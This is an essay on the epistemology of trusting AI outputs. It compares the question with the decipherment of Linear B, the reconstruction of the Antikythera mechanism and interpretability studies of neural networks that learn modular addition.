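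Claude's addition of 36 and 59 fits the same pattern. A user who believes Claude's account of carrying the one is trusting a statement. Someone who does the sum on paper has checked the answer but has learned nothing about Claude's method. Anthropic's researchers, who took the calculation apart, had to trust their software and each other, as biologists trust their microscopes and colleagues, but they didn't have to trust Claude. With a very large artefact, people usually have to combine these approaches. No one can check the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis by hand, so a reader has to trust the program that checks it. It is harder to say whether such a reader knows the theorem.

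### Testimony, instrument reading or neither?

Philosophers disagree about what someone relies on when she accepts an AI system's answer unchecked. Freiman gives the example of a car's navigation system announcing that a road is closed. The driver forms a belief from a sentence, much as she would if a passenger had told her. But most theories of testimony exclude the navigation system, because it doesn't intend to tell her anything, can't be held responsible for a falsehood, and can't betray her trust. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", although she agrees that passengers can reasonably believe them.

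Freiman doesn't think such answers are instrument readings either, because philosophers usually describe an instrument's output as a sign to interpret, not as a sentence that makes a claim. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine produces without direct human involvement and that listeners experience as similar to human speech. Palermos (2025), in *Knowledge from AI*, challenges the exclusion itself, using the idea that many agents can share in an act of testimony. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much. He suggests treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses when the comparison is useful, while keeping track of where it fails. That seems sensible, because a new name for the driver's belief wouldn't help her decide when to believe the machine.

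Duede asks what could justify such reliance in science, focusing on deep learning models, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI. He argues that a good track record isn't enough, because models with equally good test scores can behave very differently in use, and because unusual cases can be more common in the world than in the test data.

He also compares the models with instruments. A Geiger counter is reliable because radiation sets off a cascade of electrons in its tube, whatever its user believes. Seventeenth-century astronomers could rely on telescopes before anyone could fully explain how lenses worked, because the light behaved the same way regardless. A neural network's answer comes from a learned calculation, and no such physical process connects it to the thing it describes. A weather simulation is also a calculation, but scientists know the principles its programmers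 built in and roughly when they apply. Nobody knows the corresponding principles for a trained network. Žliobaitė (2025) nevertheless classes many scientific AI methods as instruments that learn from data how to turn observations into measurements, but agrees that they upset older assumptions about measurement.

The remaining comparison is with human experts. When an expert makes a claim, other experts can ask for the evidence and examine the reasoning. Duede allows that a network may have reasons for its output, but says nobody can evaluate them. He concludes that relying on these models needs a new kind of justification, which he expects to include experiments on the models themselves.

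His argument has less force against systems that write out their reasoning. In 2022 he was thinking mainly of models that give a prediction without an argument. Current models can write a proof, which a mathematician can examine as she would a colleague's. The written steps may misdescribe how the model found the result, but a valid proof supports its theorem however anyone found it. Duede himself says that opacity doesn't matter where scientists can verify an output independently, as the student did with 83 × 97. The problem remains for outputs that nobody can verify independently, such as a prediction about something scientists can't otherwise measure.

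### Who answers for an opaque model?

Koskinen thinks that relying on such outputs damages the system of trust that Hardwig described. She distinguishes trust, which a person can betray, from mere reliance, such as a climber's reliance on a rope. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who designed it, and those people can explain how it works and answer for it. But many AI systems are what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called essentially opaque, meaning that humans cannot know every step that matters to the result. Koskinen argues that scientists who use such a system depend on something nobody understands well enough to take full responsibility for.

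As an example of what can go wrong, she cites researchers who designed a small, psychedelic-looking patch that made image classifiers (programs that label the contents of photographs) report a toaster in almost any scene where the patch appeared. People can easily see that there is no toaster, but a subtler mistake could pass unnoticed into a scientific result. She doesn't have this worry about scientists who use an opaque system only to suggest ideas, which they then test by other means.

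Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that she asks for too much. Parents don't fully understand what goes on in their three-year-old's brain, but the law usually makes them liable for the damage the child does. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, nobody could trust a human researcher. Peters thinks developers can take responsibility for a model if they design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures.

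The child is a weak example, because a parent who pays for a broken window doesn't vouch for the truth of what the child says. In a reply that Peters quotes, Koskinen similarly distinguishes moral or legal responsibility from the ability to answer for a scientific claim. She says a researcher who classifies data must be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications.

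In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters compares an opaque model to a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The radiologist can point to protein deposits called plaques and cite her training and record of accuracy. Software can similarly highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output, and developers can test the highlighting by masking those parts to see whether the model does worse. The comparison is fair for training and track records, but the radiologist's pointing persuades other doctors because they already connect plaques with the disease. A highlighted patch shows only which part of the image influenced the model's output, and it supports the diagnosis only if a doctor can recognise something relevant there.

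In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) doubts that anyone needs to understand the model at all. His example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that biologists can rely on it if experiments have established how reliable it is for a given use and if they can trust the people who ran them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) likewise counts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge despite their opacity, using a theory on which scientific knowledge need not belong to any individual scientist.

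In Ortmann's answer, Hardwig's chain of authority ends properly, with testers who have evidence and can answer for it. Their evidence shows how often the system is right, but not why it gave a particular answer. That may be enough for a biologist to know what shape a protein has, but she is then like the boy whose house burned down, who knows the cause and can do little with it. A researcher who traces how a model reached an answer, and tests the explanation by altering the model, can take on more of the responsibility that Koskinen asks for. If the explanation holds up, she can give other scientists a reason to believe the answer, one that the model's developers could not have given them.

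## How can an object show what its maker was thinking?

Someone who takes an artefact apart doesn't have to trust its maker, but she needs another way to check her explanation. Researchers who study a neural network can change it and run it again. Archaeologists often have only a few damaged pieces and no one left to ask. They have still worked out what Bronze Age clerks wrote on clay tablets and roughly how a Greek instrument-maker laid out a calendar, though other people have confidently drawn nonsensical conclusions from similar material.

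### Thinking the maker's thoughts again

R. G. Collingwood, an English philosopher and archaeologist of Roman Britain, held that historians understand what people did by re-enacting the thoughts behind it. One of his examples in *The Idea of History* (1946) is a historian reading a Roman emperor's edict. To know what the edict meant, the historian has to picture the problem as the emperor saw it, consider the possible solutions and see why the emperor might have preferred this one. Collingwood believed that the historian and the emperor then have the same thought, just as two people do when they follow the same proof by Euclid.

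But a historian could easily have a thought of his own and credit the emperor with it. Collingwood's work on Hadrian's Wall suggests how to guard against this. He proposed in 1921 that the Wall was a raised walkway for sentries, not a rampart to fight from. If so, he reasoned, the Romans would also have needed watchtowers down the Cumberland coast, because raiders could otherwise have gone round the end of the Wall by boat. He searched old archaeological reports and found records of such towers, which had been largely forgotten. Archaeologists still disagree about whether the Wall had a walkway, so the towers are better evidence that the Romans wanted to watch this frontier than that sentries walked along the top.

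Collingwood also thought that a plan is easiest to recover when it works. Historians can reconstruct Nelson's plan at Trafalgar from the course of the battle because he won. The French admiral Villeneuve lost, and Collingwood concluded that nobody would ever know what he had intended. This is too strong, since a defeated admiral can leave written orders. But most objects come with no such record, and we may learn very little about what a maker had in mind from a device that never worked.

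### Assuming that the thing is well made

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett turned a similar idea into a general method. In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), he argues that we interpret books, people, machines and living things in the same way. We assume that the thing is well designed, or that the person is rational, and look for the purpose that makes the most sense. For example, if an object would be bad at removing the stones from cherries, that counts against the theory that somebody made it for that purpose.

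One of his examples is the cerce, an adjustable device that medieval masons used to build cathedral vaults. The French architect Viollet-le-Duc took it for a movable support. A later historian, John Fitchen, argued that it would have been too weak when fully extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities in the stonework that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was only a template for the curve. Only his first argument assumes that the masons designed their tools well, since the second is a prediction that can be checked by looking at the vaults.

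Dennett treats an inventor as just another user, who may misunderstand the invention or miss its best use. He also holds that sometimes no further fact, even one inside the maker's head, settles what a thing is for. If he is right, an interpreter can understand an artefact's purpose better than its maker did, which counts against the objection that the interpreter's work is derivative. But someone who asks what the maker was thinking wants a historical fact, and Dennett's method can miss it. He remarks that old flat irons now make much better bookends than irons. An archaeologist who judged them only by performance might wrongly conclude that they were made as bookends.

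The philosophers Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes argue that a theory of what artefacts are for must distinguish proper uses from accidental ones and allow for artefacts that don't work. A broken clock is still for telling the time, even if someone uses it as a paperweight. They say an object's function depends on a plan for using it, which designers typically work out and pass on to users. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had earlier complained that colleagues who assume good design in nature can invent a purpose for any feature. Dennett agrees that a plausible story isn't proof, but replies that such stories lead to further predictions, some of which turn out to be false. His reply is reasonable as long as someone checks those predictions.

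### How Ventris read Linear B

Linear B is a script that clerks in the Bronze Age palaces of Crete and mainland Greece scratched into clay tablets. The archaeologist Arthur Evans began finding the tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900, and for half a century nobody could read them or say what language they recorded. The fullest account of the decipherment is *The Decipherment of Linear B* by Chadwick (1970), a specialist in Greek dialects who took part in it.

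Scholars could learn a good deal about the tablets before they knew how any sign was pronounced. The script has about 89 signs, too many for an alphabet and far too few for one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. Many tablets also have small pictures of people, animals and pots next to numerals, so these tablets had to be lists. On some of them, the last number is the sum of the numbers above it, so the word in front of it must mean "total".

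In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober noticed that the word for "total" had two forms. Scribes used one for men and some animals, and the other for women and other animals, so the language had grammatical gender. She also found groups of words that differed only in their endings. Classicists at the University of Cambridge illustrate how she used these with the Italian word for "good", *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. In a syllabic script these would be bu-o-no and bu-o-na. The last signs are different, but a reader could work out that they share a consonant without knowing which one.

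Kober died in 1950, aged 43. Michael Ventris, an English architect who had been interested in the script since his teens, extended her method into what he called the grid. Palaima (2017) quotes him tracing it to what Kober had labelled a "tentative phonetic pattern". Signs that seemed to share a consonant went in the same row, and those that seemed to share a vowel went in the same column. For the columns he relied partly on gender. If masculine words all end in one vowel and feminine words in another, as many do in Latin, the last signs of the masculine words belong in the same column. Scribes' corrections helped too, because a scribe who changed one sign to another had usually confused two similar sounds. According to PRI (2013), the American broadcaster, Ventris compared the work to doing a crossword without the black squares marked.

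By February 1952 the grid had five columns and fifteen rows. This is a small part of it, using the numbers that scholars give the signs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 6 | 37 | 05 | 66 |
| Row 7 | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Row 8 | 30 | 52 | 06 |

One correct syllable now fixed the consonant of a whole row and the vowel of a whole column. In June Ventris made three guesses. Sign 08 was probably *a*, because it was so common at the beginning of words. Signs 06 and 37 looked like the signs for *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. If those guesses were right, the syllables in row 8 began with *n* and those in column 1 ended in *i*, so sign 30, which was in both, had to be *ni*.

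Ventris then guessed that some of Kober's groups of words were place names. Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour town near Knossos. A script that gives every consonant a vowel would spell Amnisos roughly as a-mi-ni-so, or 08-?-30-?. He found only one suitable word, 08-73-30-12. This made 73 *mi* and 12 *so*, which fit his earlier placement of 73 in the column for *i*. Another common name, 70-52-12, now ended in *-no-so*, and he read it as ko-no-so, or Knossos.

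These guesses also determined the sounds of words he hadn't relied on in making them. If 12 is *so*, then the signs in row 7 begin with *s* and those in column 2 end in *o*, so 05 is *to* and 31 is *sa*. The two forms of "total", 05-12 and 05-31, then read *to-so* and *to-sa*, which are very close to the masculine and feminine forms of a Greek word for "so much".

Ventris had expected a language related to Etruscan. He called his note on the Greek readings "a frivolous digression" and warned that they would probably end in absurdities. Decades earlier, Evans had read *po-lo* next to a picture of a horse without a mane, and he knew that *polos* was Greek for a foal. But he was so sure the language wasn't Greek that he rejected the reading.

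### A test that Ventris could not have prepared for

When Ventris announced his result on BBC radio on 1 July 1952, there were good reasons to doubt it. Judson notes in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that Ventris had sounds for only about two-thirds of the signs. His decipherment also needed very loose spelling rules. For example, scribes left out many consonants at the end of a syllable, so *pa-te* could stand for *pater*, "father". Critics calculated that one sign might represent as many as seventy syllables. With that much freedom, somebody might find Greek in almost anything. The classicist A. J. Beattie later objected that readers couldn't tell which words Ventris had used to work out the sounds, which matters because those words would make sense whether or not he was right.

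Chadwick answered Beattie with an English puzzle, in which a coded message contains the nouns XYZ and ZYX, the verbs XY and ZY, and the adjectives XYYZ and YZZ. Guessing that XYZ is GOD also gives DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD, whereas guessing CAT gives TAC, CA and CAAT, and the solver has to start again. So it doesn't matter which word the solver began with, provided that the same letter values make sense of the others. This is a good answer in principle, but the words in Linear B rarely fit together so neatly, and a text that Ventris had never seen was a more convincing test.

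The American archaeologist Carl Blegen had dug up such a text at Pylos, on the mainland, in June 1952, a few days after Ventris wrote his note. Nobody could study it until Blegen's team had cleaned it over the winter. In the spring he tried Ventris's values on it. Next to a picture of a three-legged cauldron and the number 2, he read *ti-ri-po-de*. Where there was one cauldron, he read *ti-ri-po*. The Greek for a tripod is *tripous*, and early Greek had a special ending for two of a thing. Five entries for another type of vessel followed. The word *qe-to-ro-we* appeared with pictures of four-handled pots, *ti-ri-o-we* or *ti-ri-jo-we* with three-handled pots, and *a-no-we* with a pot that had no handles. In Greek these mean roughly "four-eared", "three-eared" and "earless", and the Greeks usually called a handle an "ear".

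This was an independent test because Ventris had settled his sound values before anyone could read the tablet, and somebody else then applied them, so he could not have adjusted them to fit. The pictures provided a check on the readings, because anyone can count the handles on a pot without knowing any sounds. The words changed with the number of handles, which made a chance match very unlikely. Chadwick calls the odds against a coincidence astronomical. Nobody can calculate them exactly, since we would need to know how many other strings of syllables a hopeful reader would have accepted as Greek, but they must be very long.

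The match wasn't perfect. One entry for a single pot has the ending for two, which Chadwick explains as a scribe's mistake, and scholars went on arguing about how to translate the descriptions of the tripods. A few critics were never convinced. Palaima describes one, Young, who thought the flexible spelling had let Ventris delude himself. But one further test came in 1955, when Chadwick found the missing left end of the tablet on which Evans had read the word for "foal" in a museum in Crete. It had the words that introduced the two rows of horse-like heads, which read *i-qo* and *o-no*, "horses" and "asses".

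The people who read the tablets also learned something the clerks could not have told them. The clerks wrote a set of sounds, now spelled with a *q*, that had vanished from Greek by classical times. Linguists had predicted these sounds by comparing later languages. The clerks used them every day but could not have known that their descendants would lose them. But much of what the clerks knew is lost. One tablet records fourteen women as slaves of "the priestess" on account of sacred gold. Chadwick says nobody can tell which priestess or what gold, because the clerk was writing for people who already knew.

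### Counting the holes in a broken ring

The Antikythera mechanism is a box of bronze gears that modelled the movements of the sun and moon. Divers recovered it in 1901 from an ancient shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera. The front had a calendar ring, and under it the maker had punched a circle of tiny holes, probably for positioning the ring. Less than a quarter of the circle survives, in several pieces. A full circle of 365 holes would match the days of the Egyptian calendar, while 354 would match a lunar year of twelve months of about 29.53 days each.

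We can estimate the total number of holes by dividing the circumference of the full circle by the distance between neighbouring holes. In *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism*, the Glasgow physicists Woan and Bayley (2024) put the radius at 77.34 mm, so the circumference is 2π × 77.34, or about 485.9 mm. Their best estimate of the spacing is about 1.368 mm, which gives about 355 holes (485.9 ÷ 1.368).

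With that radius, 354 holes would be 1.373 mm apart and 365 holes 1.331 mm apart. That difference of 0.04 mm is smaller than the maker's typical spacing error of about 0.13 mm, but it adds up from one gap to the next, while the errors do not. The longest surviving piece has 37 holes, and over its 36 gaps the difference comes to about 1.5 mm.

The radius is harder to estimate because only part of the circle survives, so it has to be inferred from how strongly the pieces curve. If the holes are 1.368 mm apart, a ring of 365 needs a radius of about 79.5 mm. The middle of the 37-hole piece would then lie 3.78 mm from a straight line between its ends, compared with 3.89 mm on a smaller ring, which curves more sharply. This difference is detectable because the holes stray inwards or outwards from the circle by only about 0.03 mm. Woan and Bayley suggest that the maker scratched the circle first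 and rested the punch in the groove. Treating errors across the circle separately from errors along it made their estimate of the radius about three times as precise.

In 2020 Chris Budiselic and colleagues, who made the measurements from X-ray images, argued for a lunar calendar. But their 99% confidence interval ran from 346.8 to 367.2 holes, so it included both 354 and 365. From the same measurements, Woan and Bayley estimated 355.2 holes, with a 68% chance that the true number is within about 1.4 of that and a 99% chance that it is between 351.6 and 358.9. When they left out holes next to breaks, which damage might have shifted, the estimate fell to 354.1, give or take about 1.5. They concluded that 354 holes was 229 times as probable as 360, and that 365 was not plausible at all.

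This rules out the Egyptian year if the maker spaced the holes evenly all the way round and nobody has missed a break in the ring. It doesn't show that there were exactly 354 holes, and with all the data included, 355 is slightly more probable. We prefer 354 because we know that the Greeks followed the moon, and that it moved then as it does now.

The number of holes in the ring also affects what people believe about the rest of the device. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) assumes a 365-day ring, which the user would have had to move by one day every four years. People who used working copies kept forgetting to do this, so the paper concludes that the original must have had an extra dial to remind the user. This conclusion assumes that the device was well designed. Nobody has found the dial, and this argument for it fails if the ring had 354 holes.

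### When several designs fit

Some questions about the mechanism can't be settled this way, because the pieces needed to answer them are lost. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases where several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence. For example, the surviving sections of the zodiac ring, next to the calendar ring, for Libra and Scorpio have 30 divisions each, so the historian Derek de Solla Price concluded in 1974 that the whole ring had 12 × 30, or 360. *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front dial parts* (2025) proposes 365 instead, with signs of unequal length, because the sun appears to move through some signs faster than others. Five of its six best ways of rounding these lengths to whole days also give Libra and Scorpio 30 divisions each. Only the sections for other signs, such as Gemini and Sagittarius, could distinguish between the two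 theories, and they are missing.

The gears for the planets are harder to reconstruct. Most researchers think the mechanism displayed the planets, because its inscriptions describe them, but almost none of the gearing for this survives. Michael Wright, a former curator at the Science Museum in London, built a working model in which separate sets of gears drive a pointer for each planet. In 2010 James Evans, Christián Carman and Alan Thorndike proposed that each planet had its own small dial. In 2021 Tony Freeth and colleagues at University College London designed a more compact system based on a 462-year cycle for Venus and a 442-year cycle for Saturn, which other researchers had read in the inscriptions and published in 2016. Both numbers have small prime factors (462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11 and 442 is 2 × 13 × 17), so gears of a practical size can reproduce the cycles.

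In 1990 Dennett wrote that the mechanism was almost certainly a model of the planets, and that the proof was that it would have been a good one. But each of these reconstructions would have been a good one too, so we can't use his test to choose between them. A working model shows only that the maker could have built the mechanism that way. The inscribed numbers narrow the choice, and another fragment from the seabed might settle it.

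### Why nobody can read Linear A

Linear A is the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed. The blog post *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (AI Clambake, 2026) reports that the two scripts share about 60 syllable signs. If the shared signs kept their sounds, scholars can read much of Linear A aloud, but they don't understand it. Etruscan, which uses a form of the Greek alphabet, presents the same difficulty. Chadwick says scholars still know little of the language because they have found no close relative of it.

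Scholars know a few Linear A words, such as *ku-ro*, which means "total". They can tell because the numbers before it add up to the number after it, and addition works the same way in every language. But this method doesn't help with texts that contain no sums, such as prayers. Scholars also have far fewer texts in Linear A than in Linear B, and many of the Linear A texts are short lists of goods.

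People have offered translations anyway. Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, used Claude to write programs that search the inscriptions, and announced in 2026 that the language was an early relative of Hebrew. AI Clambake, whose author knows him, reported in June that he had translated 408 words and that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his work. His key step is to give an unread sign the sound *na*, which turns a word in a common prayer into a form of a Semitic verb meaning "to dwell". The sound and the translation support each other, so neither is an independent test of the other. Scholars also already read another sign in the same prayer as *na*. That needn't rule out his reading, since Linear B has a few near-duplicates too. A better test would be to apply his sound values to an unfamiliar text with pictures, as Blegen did with Linear B.

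A short text is even easier to misread. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon calculated that if a solver knows a message is in English, about 30 letters of a simple cipher, in which each letter stands for another, usually leave only one sensible solution. The Phaistos Disk, a clay disc from Crete, has about 240 signs stamped in a spiral, but both the script and the language are unknown. Chadwick quotes one translator who found Greek on it, beginning "Arise, Saviour!", and another who found a Semitic hymn to a "Supreme-deity". Each could choose a language and then choose sounds to suit it, and there was too little text to prove either of them wrong. More recently, Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne gave experimental sounds to all 45 of the disc's different signs. Leman Altuntaş (2026), writing for the archaeology news site Arkeonews, reports that the result resembles Linear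 A, so the disc may be in a language that nobody understands.

### When the maker shares little with us

Ventris had a known relative of the language, and Blegen could check his readings against pictures of ordinary pots. We might have neither when studying a mind very different from ours. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that interpreters need some common ground even to begin. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the mast, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can't tell which from his sentence alone. If you allowed that he might be wrong about everything, you could make his words mean anything. So you have to assume that he is mostly right, by your own standards, about the things around you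 both. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Davidson thought nobody could interpret anyone without it.

The principle of charity works well with a clerk counting pots, but less well with Chiang's metahumans. Their papers are most worth reading where they contradict human science, and a reader who assumed too much agreement would mistake their discoveries for things people already believed. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a more flexible rule, that we should credit people with beliefs we could understand them having in their situation, whether or not the beliefs are true. This lets us make sense of a Greek astronomer who thought the sun went round the earth, but it is harder to apply to a maker whose situation we can't imagine.

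In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever ask whether a program's output means anything when it tells a bank that a loan applicant is a high risk. They start from externalism rather than looking for thoughts like ours inside the program. Externalism is the view that what words mean depends partly on the speaker's history and surroundings. People were talking about H₂O when they said "water" long before anyone knew any chemistry, because that was what filled their rivers and cups. Similarly, what the program's output is about could depend on how people built and trained the program and on what it responds to in the world. Cappelen and Dever argue that existing versions of externalism fit humans too closely, and that philosophers need more general ones for AI.

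If they are right, a bank could find out what "high risk" means in the program's output even if nothing inside the program resembled a banker's reasoning. It still wouldn't know how the program rated a particular applicant, since two programs could learn from the same records and work quite differently. To find that out, someone would have to study the network's internals. Several explanations can fit the same evidence there too, but researchers can run a new experiment instead of waiting for another fragment to turn up.

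## How reliable are explanations of what happens inside a neural network?

Adding two numbers modulo *p* means adding them and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Hours on a clock work this way, with *p* = 12, so six hours after 9 o'clock is 3 o'clock. A neural network that does only modular addition can be small enough for researchers to inspect every neuron and try every possible input, so if explanations of neural networks are reliable anywhere, they should be reliable here. Several teams have analyzed such networks since 2023, and later teams have corrected earlier ones.

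### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. It was a transformer, the design that language models use, with one layer and 512 neurons. There are 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get the other pairs right, so by then it must have had a method.

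The researchers worked out this method from the weights. The network first places each number *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers go round the circle once in order, and with a higher *k* they go round several times.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles, it uses a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

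cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score and picks the answer with the highest one:

score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since *p* is prime, that happens only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, which makes *c* the right answer.

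We can follow the method by hand for 3 + 4 modulo 5, with *k* = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum. Those belong to the angle 144°, where the number 2 is. The scores agree:

| Answer *c* | *a* + *b* − *c* | Angle | Score |
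|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 504° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 432° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 360° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, one frequency isn't enough, because the best wrong answers score 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. So the network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. For example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full 113. But it scores −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer gets 5.

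To test this account, the researchers replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with what their formulas predicted. The network's error rose by only 3%, with no loss of accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

### Clock or pizza?

In the method's second step, the network must multiply cosines and sines together. A transformer can do this with attention, the part of the design that lets one piece of the input control how much another piece counts. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the whole method the clock algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59 with the attention held fixed so that it could not multiply, and the networks still learned to add.

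These networks seemed to average the two positions instead of multiplying. The point midway between two points on a circle lies inside the circle, on a line that runs halfway between their directions. Doubling the angle of that line gives the sum of the two original angles. The researchers called this the pizza algorithm, because it uses the inside of the circle and cuts it into slices, one pair for each answer. Its weakness is that the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two points get further apart. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction at all. The formula for the score shows this as an extra factor:

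score(*c*) = |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the extra factor is 0.81. It shrinks all five scores by the same proportion, so 2 still has the highest score. For 1 + 4, the factor is only 0.31, so the right answer's score is above the others by much less.

Of the two formulas, only the pizza formula makes the score depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one frequency at a time in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores. The clock formula still explained about 75%, even though it describes the wrong mechanism. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the right answer didn't show the same dependence on the difference. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design lead networks to different algorithms.

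This made large models seem harder to understand, because a lesson from one network might not apply to the next. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose you know that a number between 0 and 14 leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5. The numbers 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 fit the first clue, 3, 8 and 13 fit the second, and only 8 fits both. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still leaves a group of answers that score close to 1, and only the right answer scores well at every frequency.

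McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever *p* had factors, and at first the results seemed to fit. Then they noticed that neurons whose frequencies matched the factors behaved much like the others, so they loosened the theory to cover both.

Later in 2025, several of the same researchers re-examined the clock networks, including one that Zhong's team had published. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped all the neurons that shared a frequency instead of studying them one by one. The signals reaching these neurons formed the same filled disc in the "clock" network as in the "pizza" network. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a pizza network. Across hundreds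 of trained networks, the two designs were nearly indistinguishable by this measure. The team concluded that a pure clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

It was still unclear how the network produces a precise answer when each neuron carries only a rough signal at a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explained this for a simpler network that adds modulo 23. Neurons with the same frequency respond in waves whose peaks are spread evenly round the circle. When the network adds up these responses, their errors cancel, much as individual mistakes do in a majority vote. A neuron's final frequency depends on its random starting weights.

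Every account since 2023 has kept the circle, the frequencies and a score that peaks at the right answer. The revisions mainly concern how the network combines the two angles. The original account correctly predicts the network's answers, but according to later work, it is wrong that the attention step multiplies cosines and sines. The replacement tests of 2023 could easily have missed such an error, because averaging also produces a wave that depends on *a* + *b*.

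The explanation still has gaps. The simplest networks use every available frequency, but networks that have a second layer or learn their own positions for the numbers use only a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they wonder whether everyone has missed something important about what these networks learn.

### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Nobody knew in advance how the addition networks worked, so researchers could only test their explanations with further experiments. A stricter test compares an explanation with ground truth, a correct answer already known independently. For this, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, whose designers knew what every part was for. Many computer science students also learn how such chips work.

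An earlier project had reverse-engineered the hardware by removing the casing with chemicals, photographing the silicon under a microscope and mapping all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The map was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were an animal's behaviours, and studied the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

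First they disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Losing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Losing some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, which one game happened to need and the others didn't, but a careless researcher might conclude that one of them was specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

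Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although these had no direct role in setting it. A method for estimating which regions influence which others correctly showed that the registers, where the chip holds numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. But for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors picked up the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. They gave no overall score but concluded that none of these results came close to what a student learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

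Interpretability researchers often point out that they can change any part of a network and repeat any experiment exactly. Jonas and Kording could do both with their simulated chip, but that wasn't enough to explain how it worked. One problem was that starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once. They suggest that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also had no theory of what the parts computed, though they remark that they could have tested one fairly easily if they had known how to come up with the right one. Nanda and colleagues had an easier task because their network did only one thing and the repeating patterns in its weights suggested a formula. A language model does many things, such as writing verse and adding numbers, which makes it more like the chip running *Donkey Kong*.

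### Hiding something for researchers to find

Researchers can also create ground truth by building a known algorithm into a network. In 2023 a team at DeepMind released Tracr, software that translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Anyone studying such a network can compare their explanation with the program, but the weights are much tidier than those training would produce.

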